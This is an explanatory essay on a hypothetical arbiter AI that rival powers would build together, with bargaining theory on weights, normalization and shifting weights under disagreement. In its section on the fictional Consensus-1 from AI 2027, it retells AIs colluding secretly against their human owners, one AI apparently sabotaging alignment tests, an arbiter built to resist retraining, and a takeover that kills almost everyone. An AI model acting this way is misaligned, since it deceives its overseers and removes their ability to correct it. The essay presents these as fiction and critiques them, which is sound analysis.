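# Bargaining over the values and party weights built into a shared arbiter AI

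## What is a jointly built arbiter AI, and what must its builders settle?

A jointly built arbiter AI is an AI system that rival parties design together and then entrust with enforcing an agreement among them. The parties could be states, companies or other AI systems. Nobody has built one. The idea is discussed in a small literature on how conflicts over advanced AI might end, and it draws on older theory, mostly from economics, about how people with opposed interests divide something they all want.

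Two rivals who both prefer a deal to a fight may still fail to make one, because each expects the other to break it once that becomes advantageous. Inside a country, courts and police ease this problem, so a supplier who doubts a customer's word can still sign a contract. Great powers have no such authority above them, so their treaties depend on inspection, reputation and the threat of retaliation. An arbiter AI would provide the missing enforcement. Each party would help write its goals, check that the finished system has those goals, and give it enough control over computing hardware or weapons that no party could gain by breaking the deal. The parties would then have to trust the machine instead of each other, which may be harder.

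The arrangement also shifts the founders' dispute to the arbiter's aims. An arbiter with that much power will largely achieve those aims, so the founders have strong reason to bargain over them as hard as they would over territory or money.

### Consensus-1, a fictional arbiter

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known picture of such a system. It is fiction written as a forecast. Its five authors, working with a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they say that much of it is guesswork. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field. The story has two endings, and an arbiter called Consensus-1 appears in both.

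In the "race" ending, both countries' AIs are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers never intended. The American system, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart secretly agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its own military to begin a vast arms build-up. In 2029 the two governments back away from war by accepting the AIs' proposal to replace both systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, programmed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and each country swaps its old model for the new one under international monitoring. Consensus-1 is a real compromise, but between the two AIs rather than the two countries, and it inherits the AIs' distorted values. With no rival left, it kills almost everyone in 2030.

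In the "slowdown" ending, the bargain is between OpenBrain's model, Safer-4, and DeepCent-2. Safer-4 is loyal to the committee that oversees it, while DeepCent-2 doesn't care about China and makes Safer-4 an offer without its own owners' knowledge. They bargain over the resources of space, in a process more like a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation, and Safer-4 gets most of them because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra percent. The public sees only a decoy peace treaty. Consensus-1 enforces both the decoy and the secret bargain, and must keep doing so despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. New chips that can run only Consensus-1 replace the old ones in both the US and China.

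Kokotajlo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of arbiter in a short appendix on coordination technology (Appendix P). The new superintelligence could carry out a compromise between the parties' interests, or it could be bound always to obey a treaty they have agreed. The difference matters most when something happens that nobody foresaw. If a new weapon appeared ten years after the founding, an arbiter pursuing a compromise would choose the response that best serves the mixture of values built into it. A treaty-bound arbiter would need a clause that covers the case, and there might be none. Some writers still think this narrower design is safer.

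The appendix also contains an argument that the scheme needs no goodwill. If a country defects when 30% of its chips have been replaced, it must fight both the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the arbiter and all of its adversary's infrastructure. Hidden data centres are little help, because the converted part of the country would be obliged to hunt them down.

This is a fairly persuasive account of the later stages of a changeover. The deterrent is much weaker at 3%, though the appendix answers that the parties could convert their most important chips first. The larger gap is earlier, in the arbiter's design. There the appendix argues only that whoever can align a superintelligence to a written specification can align it to a treaty. It concedes that this is impossible today and expects it to become easy once researchers have solved superintelligence alignment. But the scenario's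 own plot depends on people being unable to check what they are getting. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese leadership tests DeepCent-2 for misalignment, using tests that the Americans supply and older Chinese models build and run. The system passes, but the Americans suspect that it sabotaged the tests, and the talks go nowhere. A government in that position could sign a treaty, watch every chip being replaced, and still end up with an arbiter that serves somebody else.

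### Proposals as of late 2026

Outside fiction, the idea has barely moved beyond the research agenda. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) includes the contents of a jointly trained successor AI's model spec in a table of examples of what advanced AIs might bargain over, alongside the allocation of computing power and legal settlements. A model spec is a document that sets out the goals and rules a developer wants its AI to follow. The table does not include a design for such an AI.

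No government appears to have proposed a shared arbiter. After a summit in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the dialogue should be limited to exchanging technical best practices and should not aim for a binding treaty. They also report two more ambitious ideas for the talks, neither of which involves a shared enforcer. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on AI in both countries, and the analyst Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could set up a mechanism for managing crises.

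The AI Futures Project, which imagined Consensus-1, does not recommend building it either. Its second scenario, *AI 2040*, sets out a plan in which the United States and China together hold superintelligence back until 2040. The authors advocate this plan but do not predict it, and they put the chance of it, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, is explicit that the deal would create no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. Kokotajlo compares this to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He pictures hundreds of people in each government calling each other back and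 forth, which is close to the opposite of handing the deal to a machine.

Something like an arbiter appears near the end of the plan. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote parts of the new scenario, gives his own reading of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. For most of the period, the plan relies on human auditors and monitored data centres. Later, countries or companies choose their AIs' values, and the AIs settle any conflicts through economic bargaining that Alexander calls incomprehensible. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear missiles but keep control of day-to-day policy. Alexander says almost nothing about the terms on which the AIs would bargain.

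The closest thing to a real proposal is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It would have every probe that leaves the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer. This "nightwatchman" would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony and uphold a narrow code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists in different star systems could also ask it to enforce their private contracts. It is therefore a treaty-bound enforcer, but it would police settlers who may not yet exist, whereas an arbiter in the *AI 2027* sense ends a stand-off between two armed rivals. The proposal leaves open how people would choose the prohibitions, and its authors would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the system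 would enforce the narrow code and nothing else.

Some other plans for international cooperation sound similar to a jointly built arbiter AI but propose something different. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* discusses an AI that several governments sponsor and oversee together, but it focuses on a coalition of democracies, which have less need of a referee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty between states, meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely.

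### What the founders have to decide

Anyone who did set out to build an arbiter would face three decisions that are easy to run together.

One thing the founders must settle is the form of the arbiter's objective. They could give the arbiter their values, combined by some formula, and let it work out what to do. The formula might be a weighted sum of what each party wants, or a rule from bargaining theory such as the one John Nash proposed in 1950. Or they could leave their values out and write down what the arbiter must do, what it must forbid, and what it must hand over and to whom.

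The founders must settle each party's share separately from the formula, because two pairs of founders could choose the same formula and give the parties very different weights. In the slowdown ending, relative power determines the weights, and the people affected never see them. Elsewhere in the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain's overseers wonder whether they could rewrite their AI's specification to balance everyone's interests equally. The overseers can't agree on whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, whether each committee member's views should get equal weight, or what balancing interests means. They mostly put these questions off because they have more pressing things to do. Real founders might be tempted to do the same, but an arbiter cannot divide anything without weights. If everyone expects the weights to follow power, that expectation does harm before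 the bargaining begins. According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 critique, the scenario's own authors warn that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial years competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk.

The founders must also decide whether the form or the shares can change later. The Consensus-1 of the slowdown ending resists all retraining. Forethought would let its nightwatchmen take updates from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote to add a prohibition, but concedes that rogue actors could alter a code that is too easy to update. The decisions are distinct, but founders can trade one against another. For example, a party might take a smaller share today in return for a review in twenty years.

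### A worked example

Bargaining theory has exact terms for most of this, which a small invented example can introduce. A and B both claim a resource worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Fighting destroys a fifth of the resource, so the winner gets 0.8.

A **utility function** assigns each outcome a number for how much a party values it. It must also cover gambles, which theorists call **lotteries**. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A party values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The simplest assumption is that utility equals the share of the resource a party gets, so half the resource and a coin toss for all of it are both worth 0.5. A party that dislikes risk would need a different scale, on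 which the certain half is worth more than the toss.

What a party expects if there is no agreement is its **fallback**. Here that means the fight:

- A's fallback is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- B's fallback is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The **feasible set** contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach together, including by lottery. In this case it is a triangle made up of every pair of non-negative utilities that add up to 1 or less. Lotteries don't enlarge it, because the parties can already divide the resource however they like. Lotteries matter when the prize is indivisible, such as sole command of an army. Without a lottery, command could go only to A or to B. Lotteries would add the points on the line between those two outcomes.

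An outcome is **Pareto optimal** if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Every division that hands out the whole resource is Pareto optimal, but fighting is not, because the fallbacks add up to only 0.80. The remaining 0.20 is the **surplus**, the total amount the parties gain from an agreement beyond what they could expect without one.

A will accept any share above 0.48 and B any share above 0.32, so they could agree to any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. All of these deals are Pareto optimal, so avoiding waste is not a reason to choose one over another. Appeals to fairness do not obviously help either, because A and B will find different principles compelling. B will favor an equal division of the resource, which gives A a gain of 0.02 over fighting and B a gain of 0.18. A will favor a 60 to 40 division, in line with the odds of victory,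 which gives A a gain of 0.12 and B a gain of 0.08.

The parties can also fail to reach any deal in the range. In DiGiovanni's model, each AI commits to a procedure for making demands, and if the final demands are incompatible, each side gets its fallback, or outside option. For example, A might hold out for 0.65 and B for 0.40. Either demand, if accepted, would leave the other side better off than a fight. But the demands add up to 1.05, which is more than the whole, so the parties fight and lose the surplus. DiGiovanni deliberately does not assume that advanced AIs would coordinate on an equilibrium or on any of the standard bargaining solutions. So even if a theory picks out a reasonable deal, A and B may not agree to it.

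If the parties sign and choose an arbiter that pursues their combined values, each party needs a **weight**, the number by which the arbiter multiplies that party's utility before adding up the total. With weights w for A and v for B, the arbiter looks for the feasible outcome that maximizes w × (A's utility) + v × (B's utility). An arbiter with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 will not necessarily divide the resource 60 to 40.

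## Can the arbiter maximize a weighted sum of the parties' preferences?

Maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' utilities is the obvious formula for a shared arbiter, and there is a good theoretical case for it. An arbiter that handles risk consistently and never overrides its founders when they all agree must in effect maximize such a sum. But the theory does not determine the weights, and weights that both sides accept can produce a very different deal from the one they had in mind.

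### Harsanyi's theorem

The central result comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He was thinking about how a society should judge policies whose results are uncertain, but the argument carries over if an arbiter takes society's place. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give an exact statement. Applied to an arbiter, the assumptions are:

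- Each party ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
- The arbiter also ranks lotteries by expected utility, on a scale of its own.
- The arbiter respects unanimity. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the arbiter. If at least one party prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the arbiter prefers the first.

The theorem's use of lotteries also implicitly assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the same outcomes. The theorem fails when parties with different values also disagree about those probabilities.

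If all of this holds, there are positive numbers a and b such that the arbiter ranks every lottery by a × (A's expected utility) + b × (B's expected utility). Each additional party adds one term to the sum.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Its example divides fruit between two people, and the version here uses a port and a mine instead. Suppose that A wants the port, B wants the mine, and neither cares what the other gets. The arbiter can grant both requests, either or neither, and it values granting neither at zero. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both parties what they want and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives A the port and B nothing, while tails gives B the mine and A nothing. Each party has an even chance of getting what it wants in both tosses, so neither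 prefers one toss to the other, and the arbiter must therefore be indifferent too. This means the arbiter values granting both requests exactly as much as the port alone plus the mine alone. When B gets nothing either way, the arbiter has to rank outcomes just as A does, so the value it puts on A's port must be A's own utility multiplied by a fixed number, which is A's weight.

Rivals often care what the other side gets. There are proofs for that case too, but they are longer and use some harder algebra, and the weights may no longer be unique.

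Requiring the arbiter to maximize expected utility can conflict with intuitions about fairness. Suppose that A and B have equal weights and both want one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it. The arbiter is then indifferent between tossing a coin for the prize and handing it to A, but B would prefer the coin toss, and many onlookers would call it fairer. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on designing an AI to act for all of humanity, argues that the designer should probably drop such intuitions where they conflict with the axioms. Rival founders have less reason to be so strict. They could keep the formula but require the arbiter to settle ties by lot.

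### From a deal to its weights

Negotiators may find the geometric version of the argument more useful, because it starts with a deal and works back to the weights. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) contains a short proof of this kind. On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because the parties can reach the points in between by lottery. The points that are better for both parties than a given Pareto optimal point all lie above it and to its right, and none of them is feasible. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, so there is a line through the Pareto optimal point with the feasible set on one side and the better points on the other. Along that line, w × (A's utility) + v × (B's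 utility) is constant for some nonnegative weights w and v. No feasible point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto optimal point. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights.

Without lotteries, the argument fails. *EE 364A (Convex Optimization)*, a set of course notes, warns that where the boundary is not convex, some Pareto optimal points may be unreachable with any weights. Suppose sole command of an army is worth 1 to the party that has it and 0 to the other, while joint command is worth 0.4 to each. If the parties will not toss a coin for command, joint command is Pareto optimal. Yet no weights that add up to 1 would make an arbiter choose it. One party must have a weight of at least 0.5, so giving that party sole command scores at least 0.5, while joint command scores 0.4.

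The weights also have to be the same everywhere. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) proves this for agents in distant parts of the universe who cooperate without communicating, but the same logic applies to copies of an arbiter running in two countries. Suppose the copy in one country could still make a change that gives B 2 units of utility and takes 1 from A, while the copy in the other could make one that gives A 1 unit and takes half a unit from B. If both made these changes, A would neither gain nor lose, and B would gain 1.5. Copies that use different weights will fail to make such trades.

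None of this helps the founders choose a set of weights, because every Pareto optimal deal, from the most generous to B to the most generous to A, has weights that support it. Harsanyi at first accepted that each observer would bring a personal weighting, but later proposed choosing the utility scales so that all the weights came out equal. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this step, and they prefer his earlier view. The step is also too easy because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out, the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so anyone can build any weights they like into the scales and call the result an unweighted sum.

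### Putting the parties on a common scale

A party's choices among lotteries determine its utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Moving the zero adds a constant to the arbiter's total, which doesn't affect the arbiter's choices, but changing the unit can. If B reports utilities from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the term 0.4 × (B's utility) becomes ten times as large, as if B's weight had risen from 0.4 to 4. B now easily outweighs A, even though B's preferences and its weight in the treaty are the same.

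The arbiter can't tell from these utilities alone which party cares more. The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi that they reflect how people choose between gambles, which need not match how strongly people feel about an outcome or how much good it does them. A government that prefers half a territory for certain to a coin toss for all of it may simply be cautious. Mongin and Pivato think extra assumptions could give the utilities the meaning Harsanyi wanted, but rivals are unlikely to accept such assumptions from each other.

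Founders therefore need a **normalization**, a rule that puts the parties' utilities on a common scale before anyone weights them. The simplest is **range normalization**, which sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. **Variance normalization** instead gives each party's utilities the same variance, which is their average squared distance from the mean. It does this by dividing each party's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

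Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) compare several such rules in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus mainly on a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but note that comparing people's utilities is formally the same problem. They judge each rule by whether it gives every theory, or every person, an equal say.

Range normalization does badly on this test because it favors anyone who sorts outcomes into only two categories. In one example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. When both theories are scaled to the same range, lying is as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the utilitarian one. The 1% theory therefore outweighs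 the other, and Sophie must tell the truth.

Suppose an arbiter serves two parties. Party A's only demand is that no foreign inspectors enter its territory, and it rates half of 100 possible outcomes at 1 and the other half at 0. Party B rates a disaster at 0, a triumph at 1, and the remaining 98 outcomes evenly split between 0.45 and 0.55. Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization doesn't change them. With equal weights, the arbiter will side with A on inspectors even if the result is B's disaster instead of one of those 98 outcomes, because A has 1 point at stake and B has at most 0.55. Variance normalization divides A's utilities by 0.5 and B's by about 0.086, so A's demand is now worth 2 points and avoiding the disaster is worth at least 5 to B. A still wins the ordinary disputes, where B has only about 1.2 points at stake, but B wins the one that matters most to it.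 Variance normalization favors parties whose strongest concerns are about rare outcomes more than range normalization does.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for variance normalization. The first measures a party's say by how far its utilities lie from complete indifference. Under the ordinary geometric definition, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires equal variance. Other definitions of distance lead to other rules, including range normalization, and they accept that this argument is not decisive. The second argument draws on the theory of voting power. It requires that a little extra weight do each party the same amount of good, as that party judges it. Under their assumptions, only variance normalization achieves this. They tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of the rules they consider. In the forum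 post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator wrote that the work had in a certain sense failed because no rule came out clearly ahead.

Rival states would face a more practical difficulty, because a variance depends on which outcomes are listed and how much each one counts. If the founders listed ten versions of B's disaster instead of one, B's standard deviation would rise and its influence over everything else would shrink. The founders can't avoid the problem by normalizing afresh for each dispute. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this can lead a decision-maker to choose X over Y, Y over Z, and then Z over X. It also makes every dispute equally important to every party. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalize once, over all the decisions that might arise, but that list would be mostly guesswork for an arbiter meant to last for centuries.

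Treutlein rejects normalizing utilities before adding them, for a different reason. A rule based only on the shape of the utilities ignores what the parties would have without a deal, so it can make one of them worse off. In his example, two players each choose between two actions, and both get 0 without a deal. Their utilities have the same spread, so variance normalization favors neither. But the total is highest when player 1 loses 1 unit so that player 2 can gain 3, and a rational player 1 would refuse that deal.

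The example is a little harsh, since player 2 is already doing what suits player 1 best and has nothing to offer, so no deal could have helped both. Still, a sensible procedure should detect that, and normalization cannot. Treutlein would have the parties use a bargaining solution to choose a point on the frontier directly, then work out the weights that support it.

### A weight is not a share

Suppose the founders have agreed on a scale and written weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into the arbiter. A and B are dividing a resource of size 1, and A gets a share x. The arbiter will keep giving A more of the resource as long as the next bit has a higher weighted value for A than for B.

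Suppose the arbiter divides a resource between A and B, weighting A's utility at 0.6 and B's at 0.4, and let x be A's share. If both utilities are linear, A gets everything, because each unit adds 0.6 to the weighted total if it goes to A and 0.4 if it goes to B. If both are square roots, each further unit adds less than the last, and the total is highest where 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(1 − x). Then x/(1 − x) is 1.5 squared, or 2.25, so A gets about 69%. If both are logarithms, the condition is 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), and A gets exactly 60%.

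| Each party's utility from a share x | A's share with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weight A needs for a 60% share |
|---|---|---|
| x | 100% | None (at 0.5, every division ties) |
| √x | 69% | 0.55 |
| log x | 60% | 0.60 |
| −1/x | 55% | 0.69 |

A delegation that announces a 60/40 deal is therefore right only in a special case. If B's delegates have linear utilities, they have given up the whole resource, and they might not notice because the weight in the treaty looks like a modest concession. In the linear case, a weight of 0.51 gives A the whole resource and a weight of 0.49 gives it nothing, so a small error in setting the utility scales could decide the entire settlement.

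The parties' utilities can also have different shapes. With both utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and the weights still at 0.6 and 0.4, A gets 89% if A's utility is linear and B's is a square root. If A's is the square root and B's is linear, A gets 56%.

Maximizing a weighted sum of the parties' preferences does not necessarily divide resources in proportion to the weights, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines two agents with equally simple goals, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. The paperclip maximizer has twice the power, so Tomasik gives paperclips a weight of 2 and staples a weight of 1, and concludes that two-thirds of the resources should go to paperclips. That is a reasonable division, but an arbiter told to maximize 2 × paperclips + 1 × staples would make no staples if both took the same resources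 to make.

Negotiators are safest arguing about outcomes. They could test the proposed objective on a wide range of cases to see who gets what, or agree on a division first and calculate the weights from it, as in the last column of the table. Even then, weights that split one resource 60/40 may split the next quite differently.

### Where a merged objective creates gains

Because the weights are so unreliable, founders might prefer to split the territory and let each side do as it likes with its part. The argument for merging their objectives is that the parties usually care about different things. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on the future. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering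 in them, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50.

Both sides can do better if the welfarists propose a compromise. They might offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would rate this guaranteed outcome at 60, so both would gain 10 points without changing their views about nature.

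An arbiter with any positive weights would look for trades like these. The welfarists may value removing a termite and removing an elephant equally, but the ecologists would object far less to removing the termite, so that choice gives a higher weighted sum. The same reasoning applies to physical resources. Tomasik suggests that paperclip makers would want planets rich in iron and carbon, while a civilization devoted to running happy simulations would want stars for energy, so both would benefit from swapping.

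The gains shrink as the parties' aims get closer to exact opposites. If the paperclip and staple maximizers are neutral about risk, a sure split of two-thirds and one-third is worth no more to them than fighting at those odds. They would still save the resources a fight would use up, but Tomasik's comparison leaves out those savings.

Some parties would turn down an equal division. Tomasik describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, whereas an even chance of getting all the matter is worth half, so it would rather gamble. It would not need to fight, because an arbiter could run the lottery peacefully. Sacred values are harder to accommodate. Tomasik notes that offering people money for something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, and that they are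 more willing to trade one sacred thing for another. A party that would refuse any risk to a holy site, however small the risk and however large the reward, does not fit expected utility theory, so no weight would represent its preferences correctly.

### A guaranteed minimum

Maximizing a weighted sum can leave a party below its fallback even when there is plenty to gain. In the earlier example of a fight over a resource, B's fallback was 0.32. With linear utilities and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the arbiter gives B nothing, so B would have done better to fight.

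Even on a curved frontier, maximizing a weighted sum can leave one party worse off than racing. Tomasik uses a frontier on which the ecologists get 100 − W²/100 when the welfarists get W. If the welfarists have a weight of 0.4 and the ecologists 0.6, the weighted sum is highest when the welfarists get about 33 and the ecologists about 89. The welfarists expected 50 from the race, so they would walk away. Equal weights give the welfarists 50, just enough to keep them in, and the ecologists 75, so the entire gain goes to the ecologists. Both sides come out ahead only if the welfarists' weight is between 0.50 and about 0.59, a narrow range that would be hard to hit while the negotiators still disagree about scales.

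The usual fix is to guarantee each party a minimum, so that the arbiter maximizes the weighted sum only over outcomes that give every party at least its fallback. In Treutlein's example this would leave both players where they started, which is the right answer when one of them has nothing to offer. In the ecologists' case, with weights of 0.4 for the welfarists and 0.6 for the ecologists, the arbiter would move along the frontier until the welfarists reached 50, and the ecologists would get 75. Equal weights with no minimum would give the same result. When a minimum changes the arbiter's choice, it in effect raises the protected party's weight, here from 0.4 to 0.5.

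Once that happens, the written weights stop mattering. The ecologists could bargain their weight up from 0.6 to 0.9 and still get 75. The parties would instead argue over how high to set the minimum, since each extra point for the welfarists takes about one from the ecologists. A minimum set exactly at the fallback leaves the protected party no better off than if it had refused to sign. Founders who want both sides to gain would have to set it higher, or choose the division by a bargaining solution such as Nash's.

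They would also have to say whether the guarantee holds on average or in every outcome. A fallback is an expected utility, so in the fight over the resource, the arbiter could satisfy B's minimum of 0.32 by giving B a 32% chance of everything and a 68% chance of nothing. If B's utility is linear in its share of the resource, B has no grounds for complaint. A real government would probably complain after losing the draw, and if it wants to be certain of getting a third of the resource, the treaty has to guarantee that share in every outcome.

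## What happens to the weights when the parties disagree about facts?

Rivals building an arbiter would probably not share the single set of probabilities that Harsanyi's theorem requires. Each might expect to win a war, or think its own economy will grow faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *New paper* (2017) that AI developers hold a wide range of beliefs about how hard alignment is.

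When the parties disagree about facts, a Pareto optimal arbiter must give more weight, as evidence comes in, to the values of whichever party predicted that evidence better. The mathematician Andrew Critch first proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) later reached the same result.

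### A bet about a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Both value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows what the other believes.

An even split is worth 20 to each. Critch and Russell compare it with a policy that is in effect a bet on the color, giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice can expect 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob can expect 27 by his. Both prefer this policy, so the even split is not Pareto optimal.

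No fixed weights reproduce the bet. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes r × (Alice's utility) + (1 − r) × (Bob's utility). Giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). So whatever color the cake is, Alice gets all of it if r is above 2/3, Bob gets all of it if r is below 1/3, and they split it if r is in between.

With a fixed weight, the robot could let color decide only when two options tie. At r = 1/3, an even split ties with giving Bob everything, so Alice can never get more than half and expects at most 20. At r = 2/3, the same limit applies to Bob. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would.

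### The rule for shifting weights

The general theorem covers an arbiter that makes a series of observations and acts after each one. Let o stand for everything it has observed so far, a for its past actions, and x for an action it might take next. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w and v, the arbiter always picks the x that maximizes

w × P_A(o | a) × E_A[U_A | o, a, x] + v × P_B(o | a) × E_B[U_B | o, a, x]

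- **w and v** are the starting weights, which the parties must bargain over.
- **P_A(o | a)** is the probability that A's prior gave to the observations, taking the arbiter's own actions as given. A party gets no credit for guessing what the arbiter would do.
- **E_A[U_A | o, a, x]** is A's expected utility from action x, by A's own beliefs after they have taken in the evidence. The arbiter never judges A's interests by B's beliefs.

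If the parties share a prior, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which brings back Harsanyi's fixed weights.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the arbiter multiplies Alice's 0.5 by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. This gives 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 90% and 10%. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. The exact starting weights hardly matter here, since any starting weight for Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet.

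The arbiter can choose between whole policies by lottery, so the set of expected utilities it can offer the parties is convex, even when each party calculates its expected utility from its own beliefs. The separating-line argument then applies, so any Pareto optimal policy maximizes w × (A's expected utility) + v × (B's expected utility), with each expected utility calculated from that party's initial beliefs.

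Suppose a coin lands on A with probability w and on B with probability v. The world works as whichever party the coin lands on believes, and only that party's utility counts. An agent that cannot see the coin has an expected payoff equal to the weighted sum above, so the best policy for this imaginary problem is also best for the real one. The agent would use its observations to guess how the coin had landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on A is proportional to w × P_A(o | a), which is the shifted weight in the formula.

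The coin is only a device for the proof, so nobody has to believe that accurate forecasts from A mean A's goals are right. The proof also shows that the weights change without any renegotiation, because the one plan the parties choose at the start already covers what to do after each possible observation.

### How quickly the weights move

After one red cake the weights are 90 to 10. If the parties disagree as sharply about a second, independent observation and Alice is right again, the odds become 81 to 1, which puts the weights at about 99 to 1. Even mild disagreements add up. If A thinks a recurring event has a 60% chance each time, B thinks 40%, and A is right, then 100 independent trials with 60 occurrences move the odds in A's favor by a factor of about 3,300. An arbiter that monitored two countries through thousands of sensors could shift the weights that far quickly.

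The observations have to be independent, however. A second look at the same red cake doesn't change the weights, because both parties now expect red. If all their disagreements depend on one fact, the weights stop moving once the arbiter has established it.

Each party signs up expecting to gain. Before anyone sees the cake, Alice expects her weight to average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and Bob expects the same of his. The weights must add up to 1, so at least one of them is too optimistic.

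Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, had already found something similar in markets. In Pareto optimal allocations among consumers with different beliefs, whether a consumer survives or vanishes in the long run depends entirely on beliefs and on how heavily each consumer discounts the future.

Desai and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which an agent walks towards a goal. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach one square and believed that every move would go as intended. Party 2 wanted it to reach a different square and believed that one move in five would slip to a neighboring square. They computed the agent's policy from both parties' goals and beliefs before watching it act.

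In the world without slips, the agent first headed for party 2's square, then turned towards party 1's after eight successful moves in a row. Party 1 had ruled out slips, while party 2 had given eight straight successes a probability of about 0.17, so the run raised party 1's weight relative to party 2's about sixfold. In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move, so party 1's weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. Under this rule, while a cautious forecaster loses influence gradually, a party loses all its influence as soon as something it called impossible happens.

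The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the grid is tiny and the agent started with both models instead of having to learn them.

### Keeping the loser in the deal

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the party losing the bet would rate its prospects during each run, using 100 simulations from every point along the path. In the world without slips, party 2 stayed hopeful until the agent turned away, and then its expected reward dropped sharply. In the slippery world, party 1's hopes collapsed after the first move. The researchers acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the parties stay willing to honor them after the bets are settled.

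States could not count on that willingness. A government whose weight had fallen from 50% to 1% would compare what it now gets with what it could get by fighting. The arrangement therefore needs an arbiter strong enough to hold the loser to the deal, and the parties would need it in place before the weights moved very far. If they let the weights shift while the arbiter ran only a few of their chips, the first large loss of weight might end the project.

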